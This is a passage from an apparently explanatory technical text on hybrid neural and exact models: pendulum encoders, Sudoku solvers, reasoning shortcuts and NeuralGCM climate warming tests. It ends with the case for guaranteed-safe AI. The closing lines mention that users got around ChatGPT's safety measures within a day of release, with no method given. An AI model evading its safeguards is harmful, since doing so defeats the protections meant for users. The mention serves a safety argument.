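A network can also come first in a hybrid model and turn raw data into the numbers or symbols that an exact component takes as input. It might estimate a pendulum's constants for an equation solver or read the printed digits of a Sudoku puzzle for a logic solver.

The exact component adds no error of its own, but every output depends on the network at inference, and the exact calculation can magnify the network's errors. For small swings, a pendulum's phase after t seconds is ω₀t, so an error of δ in ω₀ becomes an error of δ·t in the phase. If ω₀ is 2 and the estimate is 1% too high, the forecast is 0.4 radians ahead after 20 seconds, or about 6% of a cycle. If ω₀ is 1 and the estimate is 1.5, the forecast is half a cycle ahead after about 6 seconds.

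### Constants outside the training range

Wehenkel and colleagues studied hybrids that must work for many systems of the same kind, each with its own constants. An *encoder* network estimates the constants from a short recording. An equation without friction, plus a learned correction, then produces the forecast.

In their pendulum simulation, ω₀ ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 in training and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the test. The encoder received the first 5 seconds of each recording, and the model forecast the motion up to 20 seconds. At ω₀ = 1.5, a small swing takes 4.2 seconds, so the first 5 seconds contained a full cycle in nearly every training recording. At ω₀ = 0.5, it takes 12.6 seconds, so they contain less than half a cycle. The pendulum equation is equally valid at both values, but the encoder is an ordinary network that learned only from the faster pendulums.

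Their remedy, *expert augmentation*, uses the equation to make training data for the encoder:

1. Train the whole hybrid as usual.
2. With an expert's help, choose a wider range of constants that should include future cases. For the pendulum, they chose values of ω₀ from 0.5 to 3.5.
3. Take the friction that the encoder infers from a training recording, draw a new ω₀ from the wider range, and simulate a new recording with the hybrid. Repeat this for the other recordings.
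4. Freeze the equation and the learned correction, and continue training the encoder on the original and simulated recordings together. The simulation used a known ω₀, so the loss can also penalise errors in the estimate directly.

The table shows mean squared forecasting errors for APHYNITY, the smallest-correction method, before and after augmentation. The circuit contains a resistor, a coil and a capacitor.

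| System | Original, familiar constants | Original, new constants | Augmented, new constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Electrical circuit | 0.0018 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.055 | 2.7 | 0.055 |

Augmentation removed all the accuracy loss on two of the systems. On the circuit, it helped one hybrid method only a little and a second not at all. Wehenkel and colleagues explain that the circuit's constants are hard to identify from a recording. The hybrid therefore learns an inexact correction and simulates inexact recordings.

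### The assumption behind the simulated data

The theory behind expert augmentation assumes that the frozen part of the model, including the learned correction, is exact over the whole wider range. Wehenkel and colleagues, who call this assumption A1, acknowledge that it is strong because the correction was learned only from the original data.

The pendulum test happens to favour A1. Each pendulum starts at rest from at most 90 degrees, so without friction its top speed is at most √2·ω₀. This limit is 4.4 radians per second for the fastest training pendulum and 2.1 for the fastest test pendulum. The correction therefore receives angles and speeds within its training range, and only the encoder has to extrapolate. A shift towards faster pendulums would be harder, because a ReLU correction trained on slow swings would supply too little friction in the simulated recordings used to train the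 encoder.

The method can help even if A1 does not hold exactly, as long as the simulated recordings resemble the new systems more closely than the original data do. Augmented models also did better when friction coefficients moved from the training range, below 0.3, to between 0.3 and 0.6. This advantage shrank as the shift grew, because the method does not correct the learned friction term.

The real double pendulum is a stricter test, because its arms moved faster in the test data than in training and the correction had to extrapolate as well. The encoder had to estimate the starting speeds of both arms from a tenth of a second of motion, with the second arm hidden for half that time. The model then predicted the angles over a fifth of a second. After augmentation, APHYNITY forecast better than either the frictionless equation alone or a network alone. Its speed estimates under the new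 conditions were up to twice as accurate as before.

However, Wehenkel and colleagues chose the range of simulated speeds by looking at distributions that included the test data. Someone facing unknown conditions would have to guess the range. A range that is too narrow misses some cases, and one that is too wide can make the encoder less accurate under familiar conditions. With many unknown constants, no practical number of simulations can cover all the combinations.

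### Fitting the constants to each new system

Another solution is to do without an encoder. *MetaPhysiCa* (Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro, 2023) uses a library of candidate terms: a constant, the variables themselves, their squares and products, and sines. Training on 1,000 simulated systems of the same kind selects one set of terms for all the systems and fits separate coefficients for each. A sparsity penalty switches off terms that are not needed to fit the data.

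For a new system, the terms stay fixed. An optimisation routine fits the coefficients to the first part of the new recording, and a solver computes the rest. The routine fits the coefficients from scratch each time, so they cannot fall outside a training range.

The tests first changed only the starting states, then changed the constants as well. In the epidemic, for instance, the number of people who could catch the disease was ten times as large as in training. The table gives forecasting errors relative to the standard deviation of the true values, so a model with an error near 1 is of little use.

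| System | Method | Familiar | New starting states | New states and constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Network alone | 0.005 | 1.139 | 1.073 |
| | APHYNITY | 0.151 | 0.544 | 0.898 |
| | MetaPhysiCa | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.100 |
| Predator and prey | Network alone | 0.193 | 1.056 | 0.969 |
| | APHYNITY | 0.421 | 3.937 | 1.281 |
| | MetaPhysiCa | 0.049 | 0.129 | 0.434 |

On a pendulum, MetaPhysiCa's errors were up to four times smaller than those of the best alternative.

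MetaPhysiCa succeeded because it found the true equation for all three systems, which it could do because its library contained every term of those equations. Mouli and colleagues gave APHYNITY much less to start with. Its epidemic equation included recovery but not infection, so a network had to learn how the disease spread. The epidemic and predator–prey data also contained no noise, which makes coefficients much easier to fit.

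Learning the terms from many systems was essential. Two older methods that had to find both the terms and the coefficients from the start of the new recording mostly produced equations too unstable to solve. Even with the right terms, a short recording may not determine the coefficients well, which probably explains the error of 0.434 in the last column.

Mouli and colleagues did not compare MetaPhysiCa with expert augmentation. Expert augmentation needs a nearly complete equation and a plausible range for its constants, whereas MetaPhysiCa needs a list of terms that includes the right ones, but no range for their constants.

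With either method, users can check an estimate by simulating the part of the recording they already have. If the encoder returns 1.5 for a pendulum whose ω₀ is 1, the simulated swing will differ visibly from the first 5 seconds of the real one. When the network supplies symbols, however, wrong symbols can pass every available check.

### A valid grid from misread digits

A Sudoku solver must complete a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses Sudoku to compare systems that learn the rules with systems that are given them.

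SATNet learns the rules from solved puzzles by fitting a continuous version of a logic problem. It solved 98.3% of puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, the range it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. The rules are the same in both sets, but fewer given digits leave more to deduce. AKOrN, a network built from coupled oscillators, solved 89.5% of the sparser puzzles by running 4,096 times on each one and choosing among the answers with a learned energy score.

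The exact component in NeurASP is a logic solver. A network reads images of the given digits in a Sudoku and assigns a probability to each possible reading, and the solver then finds a grid that obeys the rules. NeurASP was trained on only 25 examples, and every grid it produced satisfied all the constraints. A network that also had to learn the rules needed 216,000 examples. NeurASP had much less to learn because people had written the rules down, and Kong and colleagues regard that as the main advantage of the design.

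The solver guarantees that the grid obeys the rules and agrees with the digits as the network read them. The grid solves the printed puzzle only if the network read every digit correctly. If a network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all 30 digits of a puzzle correctly 74% of the time.

The Sudoku rules expose some of these errors. If a misread digit repeats another in its row, no valid grid exists, and the solver can report this or try the next most likely reading. But if the network reads every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, the solver returns a grid with 18 wrong cells and no violations, because the rules only require digits to differ from one another. A valid grid stays valid under all 9! = 362,880 ways to label its digits, so the rules cannot be used to tell which labeling is correct.

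### Checking every answer

Kong and colleagues argue that builders should prefer an exact component when people can state the constraints exactly, checking an answer takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. In the system they propose, a network suggests an answer and an exact checker tests it. If the answer fails, the network receives a list of the violations and tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, an exact solver takes over. Every answer that reaches the user has either passed the checker or come from the solver, so it satisfies the constraints however bad the network is. If the network were AKOrN, the solver would handle the 10.5% of sparse puzzles that AKOrN gets wrong.

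Their own timings weaken the case for using a network to solve Sudoku. An exact solver needs about 42 microseconds for the hardest puzzles, while one pass through a network takes about 10 milliseconds. The network is useful only for reading the digits. The proposal makes more sense for problems that exact solvers solve slowly, such as planning delivery routes with time windows. For that routing problem, Kong and colleagues report that one neural method broke the constraints in 38.22% of cases, and that a method with repeated refinement reduced this to 0.03%. Those remaining cases would still need a fallback solver.

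A checker also guarantees only the properties it checks. One of their examples, a system that tests the programs it writes, raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems from 80% to 91%. Tests cover a few inputs, so a program can pass them and still be wrong.

Kong and colleagues cite GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of difficult Sudoku variants as evidence that scale alone will not solve the problem. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so this score does not describe what general models can do now. These models can also write a program that calls an exact solver, and Kong and colleagues accept this as a form of their design if the surrounding system requires the model to call the solver and use its result. Otherwise, the model may answer without calling the solver or ignore its result. Even with this requirement, the model may translate the puzzle incorrectly, and the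 solver cannot detect that error.

Kong and colleagues say a network would refute their position if it had no solver, no checker and no rules built into its architecture, yet broke the constraints in fewer than 1% of cases on an out-of-distribution benchmark fixed in advance. Such a result would show that learned rules can be reliable enough for many uses, but it would not prove that any particular answer was valid.

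### Right answers from wrong symbols

Labelling every symbol in every image is expensive, so builders often train the reading network only on the final answers. The exact component computes an answer from the network's symbols, and training adjusts the network until the answers are right. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a problem with this approach called a *reasoning shortcut*, where the system gives accurate answers and obeys all the rules but the network assigns the wrong meanings to its symbols.

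*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example in which a network must classify images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The training data pairs images of 0 with images of 3, and images of 1 with images of 2. Each pair's label is its sum, which is always 3. The exact component adds the two digits the network outputs.

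Suppose the network gives a different digit to each kind of image. Only 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 make 3, so the first pair of images can take either {0, 3} or {1, 2}, and the second pair takes the other. Each pair can be in either order, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
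| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

All eight assignments of digits to kinds of image give the right sum for every training pair, but seven of them give at least one kind of image the wrong digit. If the network may also use the same digit for two kinds of image, there are 16 such assignments, and 15 are wrong.

The error appears when the pairs change. Under the fourth assignment, the network labels an image of 0 as 3 and an image of 1 as 2. The exact component correctly adds these labels to get 5, but the true sum is 1.

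### Why more data may not help

More images of the same pairs would not rule out any of the eight assignments. New pairs can help in this example, but for some rules the shortcuts remain even when the data covers every possible case.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two identically, so a network that confuses them still gives the right answer in every scene, including scenes with both or neither. A dataset of scenes labelled only "stop" or "go" therefore cannot reveal the mistake.

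They also count the shortcuts for a rule that reports whether two binary digits differ. The inputs 00 and 11 give "same", while 01 and 10 give "different". Suppose the data includes all four inputs and the network reads both digits together. It can report 00 as either 00 or 11 without changing the answer, and it has two choices for each of the other inputs. That makes 2⁴ = 16 assignments, of which 15 are shortcuts. In general, if M combinations of symbols give the same answer, that answer multiplies the number of assignments by M to the power M, which is 27 for M = 3 and 3,125 for M = 5.

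A shortcut does no harm as long as users only need correct answers to the same question under the same conditions, but it can cause errors when they reuse the symbols for something else. Suppose an ambulance maker takes the car's network and adds a rule that allows ambulances to pass red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would drive on with people in the road. The car's explanations would also be misleading, since it would report a red light when it had stopped for a pedestrian.

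Shortcuts also undermine formal proofs about the system. An engineer might prove that a car always stops when its network detects a pedestrian. The proof relies on the network to identify pedestrians, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people the network reports as something else.

### Symmetries in the rules

Takemura and colleagues attribute shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the symbols that leave every rule satisfied. In the digit-sum example, no rule connects the images of 0 and 3 with the images of 1 and 2, so 0 can swap with 3 whether or not 1 swaps with 2.

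This can happen even when the rules connect all the symbols. In one example, three kinds of image stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and counting wraps around so that 0 follows 2. One rule requires the second image's digit to be one more than the first's, and another requires the third's to be one more than the second's. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy both rules. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, so a test that looks only for swaps would miss these shortcuts.

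Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows any shortcut is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a logic solver can search for an alternative assignment before training. They ran such a search, limited to 10,000 alternatives, on eight benchmark tasks, and each took less than a second. They then repaired the tasks by repeatedly finding a shortcut and adding the correct label for one symbol that the shortcut mislabeled. The table shows four of the tasks.

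| Task | Symbols to learn | Wrong assignments | Wrong one-to-one assignments | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 9 | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Visual patterns | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Driving | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |

For the sums, one or two labels were enough, because the rules determined the rest. For the patterns and the driving task, the procedure labelled every symbol, so the rules saved no labels. The counts for these two tasks are upper limits, because Takemura and colleagues used only a few artificial examples of each, and a full dataset would rule out more assignments.

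The procedure failed on another driving task with 21 symbols, even when allowed up to 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding a minimal repair. But an implementation error seems more likely, because each round should fix a new symbol, and 21 labels would fix them all.

### Remedies

Labeling the symbols is the most direct remedy, and a few well-chosen labels can be enough. In the digit-sum example, telling the network which image is a 0 also identifies the 3, which leaves two of the eight assignments. Also labeling the image of 1 leaves only the correct assignment. A single label cannot be enough in this example because it has only four possible values, too few to distinguish eight assignments. In the circular example, one label determines all three digits.

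Better-chosen tasks can remove shortcuts without any labels for individual symbols. Suppose the training data also includes images of 0 with images of 1, labelled 1, and images of 0 with images of 2, labelled 2. Write a, b and c for the digits that the network gives to the images of 0, 1 and 2. Then

a + b = 1, a + c = 2, b + c = 3

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2a = 0. So a is 0, b is 1, c is 2, and the image of 3 must be 3. The two additional kinds of pair remove all the shortcuts. Similarly, training one network on both the ordinary driving rule and the ambulance rule would penalise it for confusing pedestrians with red lights.

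The network's architecture can also rule out shortcuts. In the example with two binary digits, using the same network to read each digit separately reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. The remaining shortcut reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Requiring a different symbol for each kind of image removed all the shortcuts in two of Takemura and colleagues' eight tasks, as in the first row of the table.

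Another approach uses prototypes, which are stored examples of what each symbol should look like. The network chooses a symbol by comparing a new image with these examples, which makes it harder for the network to use "pedestrian" for a red light. If people have to label the examples, the labelling takes little effort. Marconato and colleagues conclude that finding effective remedies without substantial labelling effort is still an open problem.

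When builders cannot remove the shortcuts, they can try to detect which symbols are unreliable. Training does not favour any of the assignments that fit equally well, so separately trained networks may learn different ones. If the networks agree on every answer but disagree about which images show pedestrians, the training data has not determined that symbol. Agreement about a symbol is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

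Marconato and colleagues describe a theorem for systems in which the correct symbols determine the answer. If no shortcut remains, meaning that no wrong assignment fits, and the exact component meets a technical condition on how it handles uncertain symbols, then any network that fits unlimited training data as well as possible identifies the symbols correctly. The guarantee covers only inputs that the training distribution can produce. A network that has learned the right meaning of every digit can still misread digits in unfamiliar handwriting, just as the tumour classifier did worse on slides with a different stain, and the exact component would then compute a valid answer from the wrong digits.

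## Hybrid climate models under warming they were not trained on

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, often 100 kilometres or more wide, and each column into layers. The equations for large-scale air motion are well known, and modellers have spent some 70 years refining ways to solve them. Clouds and thunderstorms are too small for the grid, so models such as ICON represent them with approximate formulas called parameterizations. These formulas cause many of the models' errors, which makes them an obvious target for machine learning.

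The hard part is that people want to know about a warmer climate, and no detailed record of one exists. A network can learn from several decades of weather, but a world with seas 4 kelvin warmer has no counterpart in that data. (A difference of 1 kelvin, or K, is the same as 1 °C.)

### Known equations plus learned tendencies

NeuralGCM, a model of the global atmosphere built mainly at Google, is the best-studied hybrid of this kind. As described by Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, it has the same additive form as the pendulum model:

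dX/dt = Φ(X) + Ψ(X)

The state X contains the wind, temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, cloud water and cloud ice. The specified component Φ, called the *dynamical core*, solves the equations of motion on a rotating planet together with conservation of mass, the ideal gas law and the thermodynamics of air. It assumes that the pressure at each height balances the weight of the air above.

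The learned correction, Ψ, is a network that processes one column at a time, using the same weights for every column. Its inputs include the column's state and horizontal gradients, the incoming sunlight, the sea-surface temperature and the sea ice. It outputs rates of change, or tendencies, for the wind, temperature and water at every level. Kochkov and colleagues trained it by backpropagating through the solver, first on 6-hour forecasts and later on forecasts of several days. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

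To simulate a climate, users prescribe the sea-surface temperature and sea ice and let the model run for decades. In a warming test, they raise the sea-surface temperature by the same amount everywhere.

The core's equations, including those for how winds carry heat and moisture between columns, keep the same form in any climate. The network must provide the heating from sunlight and infrared radiation, condensation, storms, evaporation and friction, and it also compensates for the core's numerical errors. Its last layer is linear, so its output has no fixed limit, and no energy budget prevents it from adding heat to a column without a source for that energy. Its inputs do not include carbon dioxide or ozone.

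Kochkov and colleagues also trained a version without the core. The hybrid was more accurate, but the accuracy of both models depended on the number of training years in much the same way, so the known equations did not reduce the amount of data needed.

A later version enforces one conservation law exactly. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, added a second network that predicts rainfall, and calculated evaporation from the column's water budget:

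evaporation = rainfall + net water that the learned physics adds to the column

If the learned physics removes 4 millimetres of water a day and the rainfall network predicts 6, evaporation must be 2. If the rainfall network predicts 9 instead, evaporation becomes 5 and the water budget still balances. The constraint therefore passes errors in rainfall on to evaporation without correcting them.

In simulations of the recent past, this version had an average rainfall error of 0.45 millimetres per day, compared with 0.74 for 37 conventional models. All 37 of its 20-year runs remained stable. Of 37 runs that Kochkov and colleagues made with the original version, only 22 completed 40 years. They also show a failed run of a finer-resolution version, in which temperatures looked realistic on day 388, but an unrealistic local change appeared in the southern Indian Ocean on day 389 and had spread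 across that ocean by day 392. Such failures are examples of the error growth that the bounds for repeated steps allow.

### The first warming tests

Kochkov and colleagues first tested mild extrapolation. They trained one version of NeuralGCM on data up to 2000 and used it to forecast the weather in the following 21 years. Its accuracy changed little for most variables but declined somewhat for temperature and humidity. In another test, NeuralGCM's errors stayed about the same for five years after its training data ended, while those of GraphCast, a forecasting model with no dynamical core, grew by a few percent.

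Kochkov and colleagues then raised the sea-surface temperature by 1, 2 and 4 K in 34-year runs. At +1 K and +2 K, the results broadly resembled those of CESM, a conventional climate model. The upper part of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, warmed strongly, the polar regions warmed more than elsewhere, and the southern jet stream shifted. Some details differed from CESM's results, including the direction of the wind changes in the tropics. At +4 K, the pattern of warming was very different from that at the smaller increases, and they judged it unrealistic.

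Warming also made the simulations less reliable over time. Of the eight runs at each level, six completed the 34 years at +1 K, six at +2 K and four at +4 K. The runs that finished drifted relative to the unwarmed run. The drift was about 0.25 K by the end at +1 K, and it was largest at +4 K. The detailed comparison used one run per level, all from the same starting date, because that date gave stable runs throughout.

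### A larger test

Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, repeated the test with more runs. They made three 36-year runs at +2 K and three at +4 K, plus 20 runs of one year each at +1, +2, +3 and +4 K. They class +3 K and +4 K as out of distribution because sea-surface temperatures in most regions rarely vary by more than 2 K from year to year. They used seven conventional models run at +4 K as their reference.

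The table gives the change in each quantity per degree of sea-surface warming. Air temperature is measured near the surface, and both quantities are global averages.

| Model and length of run | Sea-surface warming | Air warming (K per K) | Rainfall increase (% per K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 36 years | +4 K | 1.05 | 3.44 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | +2 K | 0.97 | 4.20 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | +4 K | 0.75 | 4.08 |
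| NeuralGCM, 1 year | +1 K | 1.01 | 3.80 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year | +2 K | 0.94 | 3.84 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year | +3 K | 0.89 | 3.82 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year | +4 K | 0.89 | 3.68 |

Chen and colleagues average the two sets of long runs and find that, per degree, the air warms by 0.86 K and rainfall increases by 4.14%. They conclude that these figures closely match the conventional models. For air temperature, the average hides a large shortfall at +4 K, where NeuralGCM's air warmed by 3.0 K in the long runs and the conventional models' air by 4.2 K. The first 2 K of sea-surface warming raised NeuralGCM's air temperature by 1.94 K, but the next 2 K added only 1.06 K.

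Chen and colleagues attribute the weak warming to missing land feedbacks. The conventional models simulate land that warms and dries, while NeuralGCM has no separate land model. This could explain why NeuralGCM warms too little, but it does not obviously explain why the response per degree is smaller at +4 K than at +2 K. That decrease would occur if the network's response levelled off outside its training range, but the experiments do not isolate this cause.

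Rainfall increased somewhat more in NeuralGCM than in the conventional models, and the difference is larger relative to the warming of the air itself. At +4 K in the long runs, NeuralGCM's rainfall rose by about 5.4% per degree of air warming, compared with 3.3% in the conventional models. Rain and heating are linked in the real atmosphere because condensing water releases heat. NeuralGCM calculates them with separate networks, and Chen and colleagues say further work is needed to find out whether it captures this link at middle latitudes.

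### Errors higher in the atmosphere

In the conventional models, the tropical upper troposphere warms by about 2 K for each degree of warming at the sea surface, because rising moist air releases more heat in a warmer climate. NeuralGCM broadly reproduced this. Between the surface and a height of about 16 kilometres, its warming pattern had a correlation of 0.62 with that of the conventional models, where 1 is a perfect match. Including the stratosphere reduced the correlation to 0.39, because NeuralGCM cooled the tropical stratosphere too much and overheated the air at similar heights outside the tropics.

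Chen and colleagues identify a likely reason for the cooling. Over recent decades, the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss, while the sea surface has warmed. A network that receives the sea-surface temperature but neither gas can learn only that warm seas accompany a cold stratosphere. The warming test raised the sea-surface temperature, but the calculation included neither gas, so the cooling was probably spurious. This error could not be detected in the historical data, because the two trends occurred together throughout.

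Training also placed few constraints on the stratosphere. Although 11 of the model's 37 levels lie above about 16 kilometres, the loss function directly compared only four stratospheric levels with the data.

The immediate cause of the tropical cooling was that air rose too strongly, and rising air expands and cools. The core uses a correct equation to calculate this cooling from the winds, but the network is still on the inference path because the winds depend on its output at every earlier step.

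The errors extended to the circulation below. In the conventional models, the jet streams moved towards the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude per K in both hemispheres. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet moved by 0.20 degrees, which was not statistically significant, and the southern jet moved 0.64 degrees towards the equator. Chen and colleagues trace the jet errors to how the model's weather systems transport momentum and heat. NeuralGCM reproduced the widening of the tropical circulation but not its weakening. They attribute the missing weakening to learned convection that does not respond correctly to unfamiliar warming, and suspect that the coarse grid also contributed.

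### Two versions of NeuralGCM

Chen and colleagues got more plausible results at +4 K than Kochkov and colleagues did, but they tested a different version of the model. Kochkov and colleagues used a deterministic version trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 onward. Chen and colleagues used the version with the exact water budget, which was trained on ERA5 and satellite rainfall from 2001 to 2018. That version also adds random variations to the network's inputs, so repeated runs differ, and includes other changes meant to improve stability. Chen and colleagues also fixed the global average surface pressure, which keeps the total mass of air constant.

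The comparison cannot show which change helped because there are too many differences. In particular, it gives no evidence that the exact water budget improved the response to warming. In both studies, the results are closer to those of conventional models at +2 K than at +4 K.

### Does the dynamical core help with observed trends?

Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, compared the deterministic NeuralGCM with ACE2, a climate model learned entirely from data. They ran each model 37 times with observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice, and counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value for 1981 to 2014 lay within the middle 90% of the runs.

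Both models captured the rapid warming of the Arctic. ACE2 was better at reproducing warming near the surface across the tropics and middle latitudes, and at greater heights in the northern middle latitudes. NeuralGCM warmed the tropics and southern middle latitudes too much near the surface. Results were mixed for trends in the hottest day of the year:

| Region | Conventional models | NeuralGCM | ACE2 |
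|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | captured | captured | captured |
| US Midwest | too large | captured | not captured |
| US Southwest | captured | too small | not captured |

Neither learned model captured the drying of arid regions, although both generally came closer than the conventional models.

ACE2's results are notable because it has no equations of motion and was trained on only 19 of the 34 years compared, while NeuralGCM was trained on all 34. However, ACE2 also has a finer grid and takes the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of NeuralGCM's dynamical core, which solves the equations of motion.

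Rucker and colleagues point out that the test doesn't measure extrapolation to a much warmer climate either. The sea-surface temperatures were historical and already contain much of the warming signal, so a fully learned model could do well in this test and badly at +4 K. Zanna, Gregory and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* that fully learned climate models seem to respond too little to external forcing, the outside influences that change a climate.

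### Better inputs and warmer training data

Networks can extrapolate better if their inputs change less between climates. Air can hold roughly 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, or about 30% more at +4 K, so the amount of vapour in a warmer climate can exceed anything in today's data. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a fraction of the maximum the air can hold, stays in a similar range. Using it as an input applies knowledge of the process to bring new inputs closer to the training range, as the sine and cosine features did in the earlier experiment.

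*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (Germain, Balogh and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the French atmosphere model ARP-GEM. One network learned to imitate the heating and drying that the model's conventional scheme calculates for deep convection (thunderstorms and similar tall clouds). A second network first predicts whether there is any convection, since the scheme is inactive in about 90% of columns. The networks were trained on one simulated year of the present climate, then replaced the scheme's heating and drying calculations in five-year runs.

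The table shows how far rainfall departed from that of the same model with its conventional scheme, as a root-mean-square error.

| Humidity input | Climate | Rainfall error (mm per day) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Present | 0.651 |
| Absolute | +4 K | 0.976 |
| Relative | +4 K | 0.845 |

Using relative humidity as an input removed about 40% of the increase in error and reduced the error in outgoing infrared radiation at +4 K from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre. But it made the predicted pattern of reflected and absorbed sunlight less accurate, possibly because the model produced too much liquid cloud. Germain and colleagues attribute the remaining loss of accuracy to temperature and other inputs, which still move outside their training range in a warmer climate.

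All the runs were stable for five years, including those with absolute humidity, so stability did not indicate which network was more accurate. The design may have helped keep the runs stable, because the network replaced only part of one scheme, while NeuralGCM's network supplies almost all the unresolved physics.

Germain and colleagues then trained the network on a simulation at +4 K. It worked well both at +4 K and in the present climate. It was more accurate in the present climate than the network trained on present data was at +4 K. They explain this using earlier work by O'Gorman and Dwyer, which found that a column outside the tropics in the warmer climate resembles a tropical column today. Data from the warmer climate therefore covers most present conditions, but its hottest columns have no equivalent in present data.

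Training on a warmer climate turns much of the extrapolation into interpolation, but the data has to come from a simulation. Here it came from the scheme the network was imitating, and running that scheme at +4 K gives the exact target. The experiment therefore directly tests how well the network extrapolates the scheme, but not whether the scheme is right. Even in the present climate, the conventional model's rainfall differs from observations by about 1 millimetre per day, slightly more than the network's rainfall differs from the model's at +4 K.

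### Conservation laws are not enough

Zanna and colleagues conclude that enforcing conservation of mass and energy does not ensure that a model generalises to new climates, and can sometimes reduce accuracy or stability. The first conclusion applies to any hard constraint. For example, a network can conserve energy exactly and still put the heat at the wrong height.

The evidence for harm is weaker. Zanna and colleagues cite a study of strict mass conservation in models of how rainfall becomes river flow, which is not direct evidence about the stability of a climate model. Yuval and colleagues' work shows one way a correct law could cause trouble. Their satellite rainfall data was inconsistent with the moisture in ERA5, so a model with a closed water budget could not match both. They therefore gave less weight to ERA5's humidity. With this adjustment, they found potential advantages in enforcing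 the budget over predicting rainfall separately.

A network can predict the flow of heat or mass between neighbouring layers instead of each layer's rate of change. The total is then conserved automatically, because whatever leaves one layer enters the next. Zanna and colleagues consider this approach, along with using inputs that vary less between climates, more promising than adding constraints to a standard network.

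Zanna and colleagues also describe an ocean model in which a conventional scheme limits mixing near the surface according to the energy available, and a learned formula sets only how the strength of mixing varies with depth. A simulation of 1970 to 2014 with interacting atmosphere, ocean and sea ice remained stable. They attribute this stability to both the conventional scheme and training data that covered a wide range of conditions. In ocean-only tests, learned mixing of this kind made the simulated depth of the mixed surface layer more accurate in the tropics in summer, but appeared to make tropical sea-surface temperatures less accurate.

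Feedbacks between parts of a climate model can cause failures that a conservation law does not address. One network was trained to correct sea ice in a model of the ocean and ice, then moved to a model that also simulated the atmosphere. Its corrections could trigger convection in the Southern Ocean, which led to rapid melting the following summer as the shrinking ice reflected less sunlight. Retraining on data from the full model greatly improved the results because those data included the feedbacks. The confidence gate in ICON also responds to unfamiliar states, but it depends on a learned estimate of error.

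### When the reference is another model

Nobody has measured an atmosphere above seas 4 K warmer than today's, so all these warming tests compare one model with others. The seven conventional models in Chen and colleagues' study agree closely on near-surface warming, with a standard deviation of 0.04 K per K, largely because they all use the same prescribed change in sea-surface temperature. They can also share errors in how they represent convection.

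Rucker and colleagues found that conventional models overestimated the warming of the tropical upper troposphere between 1981 and 2014, while both NeuralGCM and ACE2 captured it. If a hybrid model warms that region less than the conventional models do at +4 K, it may therefore be correcting their error or making one of its own. The comparison at +2 K also assumes that the reference models' response is proportional to the amount of warming, because they were run only at +4 K and their results were divided by the warming.

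Knowledge of the mechanism can provide stronger evidence than agreement between models. NeuralGCM lacks the relevant inputs, so its stratospheric cooling would be suspect even if the conventional models had cooled by the same amount. We have no comparably clear argument about global rainfall, and we cannot tell from the difference between NeuralGCM and the conventional models which is closer to the truth.

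## The wider case for structured models as a route to predictable AI

Hybrid climate models are one instance of a wider argument about how to make AI systems predictable. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet.
2. Only a statement about every input can rule out failures on the untested ones.
3. People can prove such statements only about systems with explicit structure.
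4. So where failures are costly, people should build systems around specified components.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the case for structured models as a route to predictable AI. They argue that the most capable AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that tests alone cannot show that a system meets them.

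### What tests can establish

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ different 100-word inputs to a chatbot, so testing them all is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

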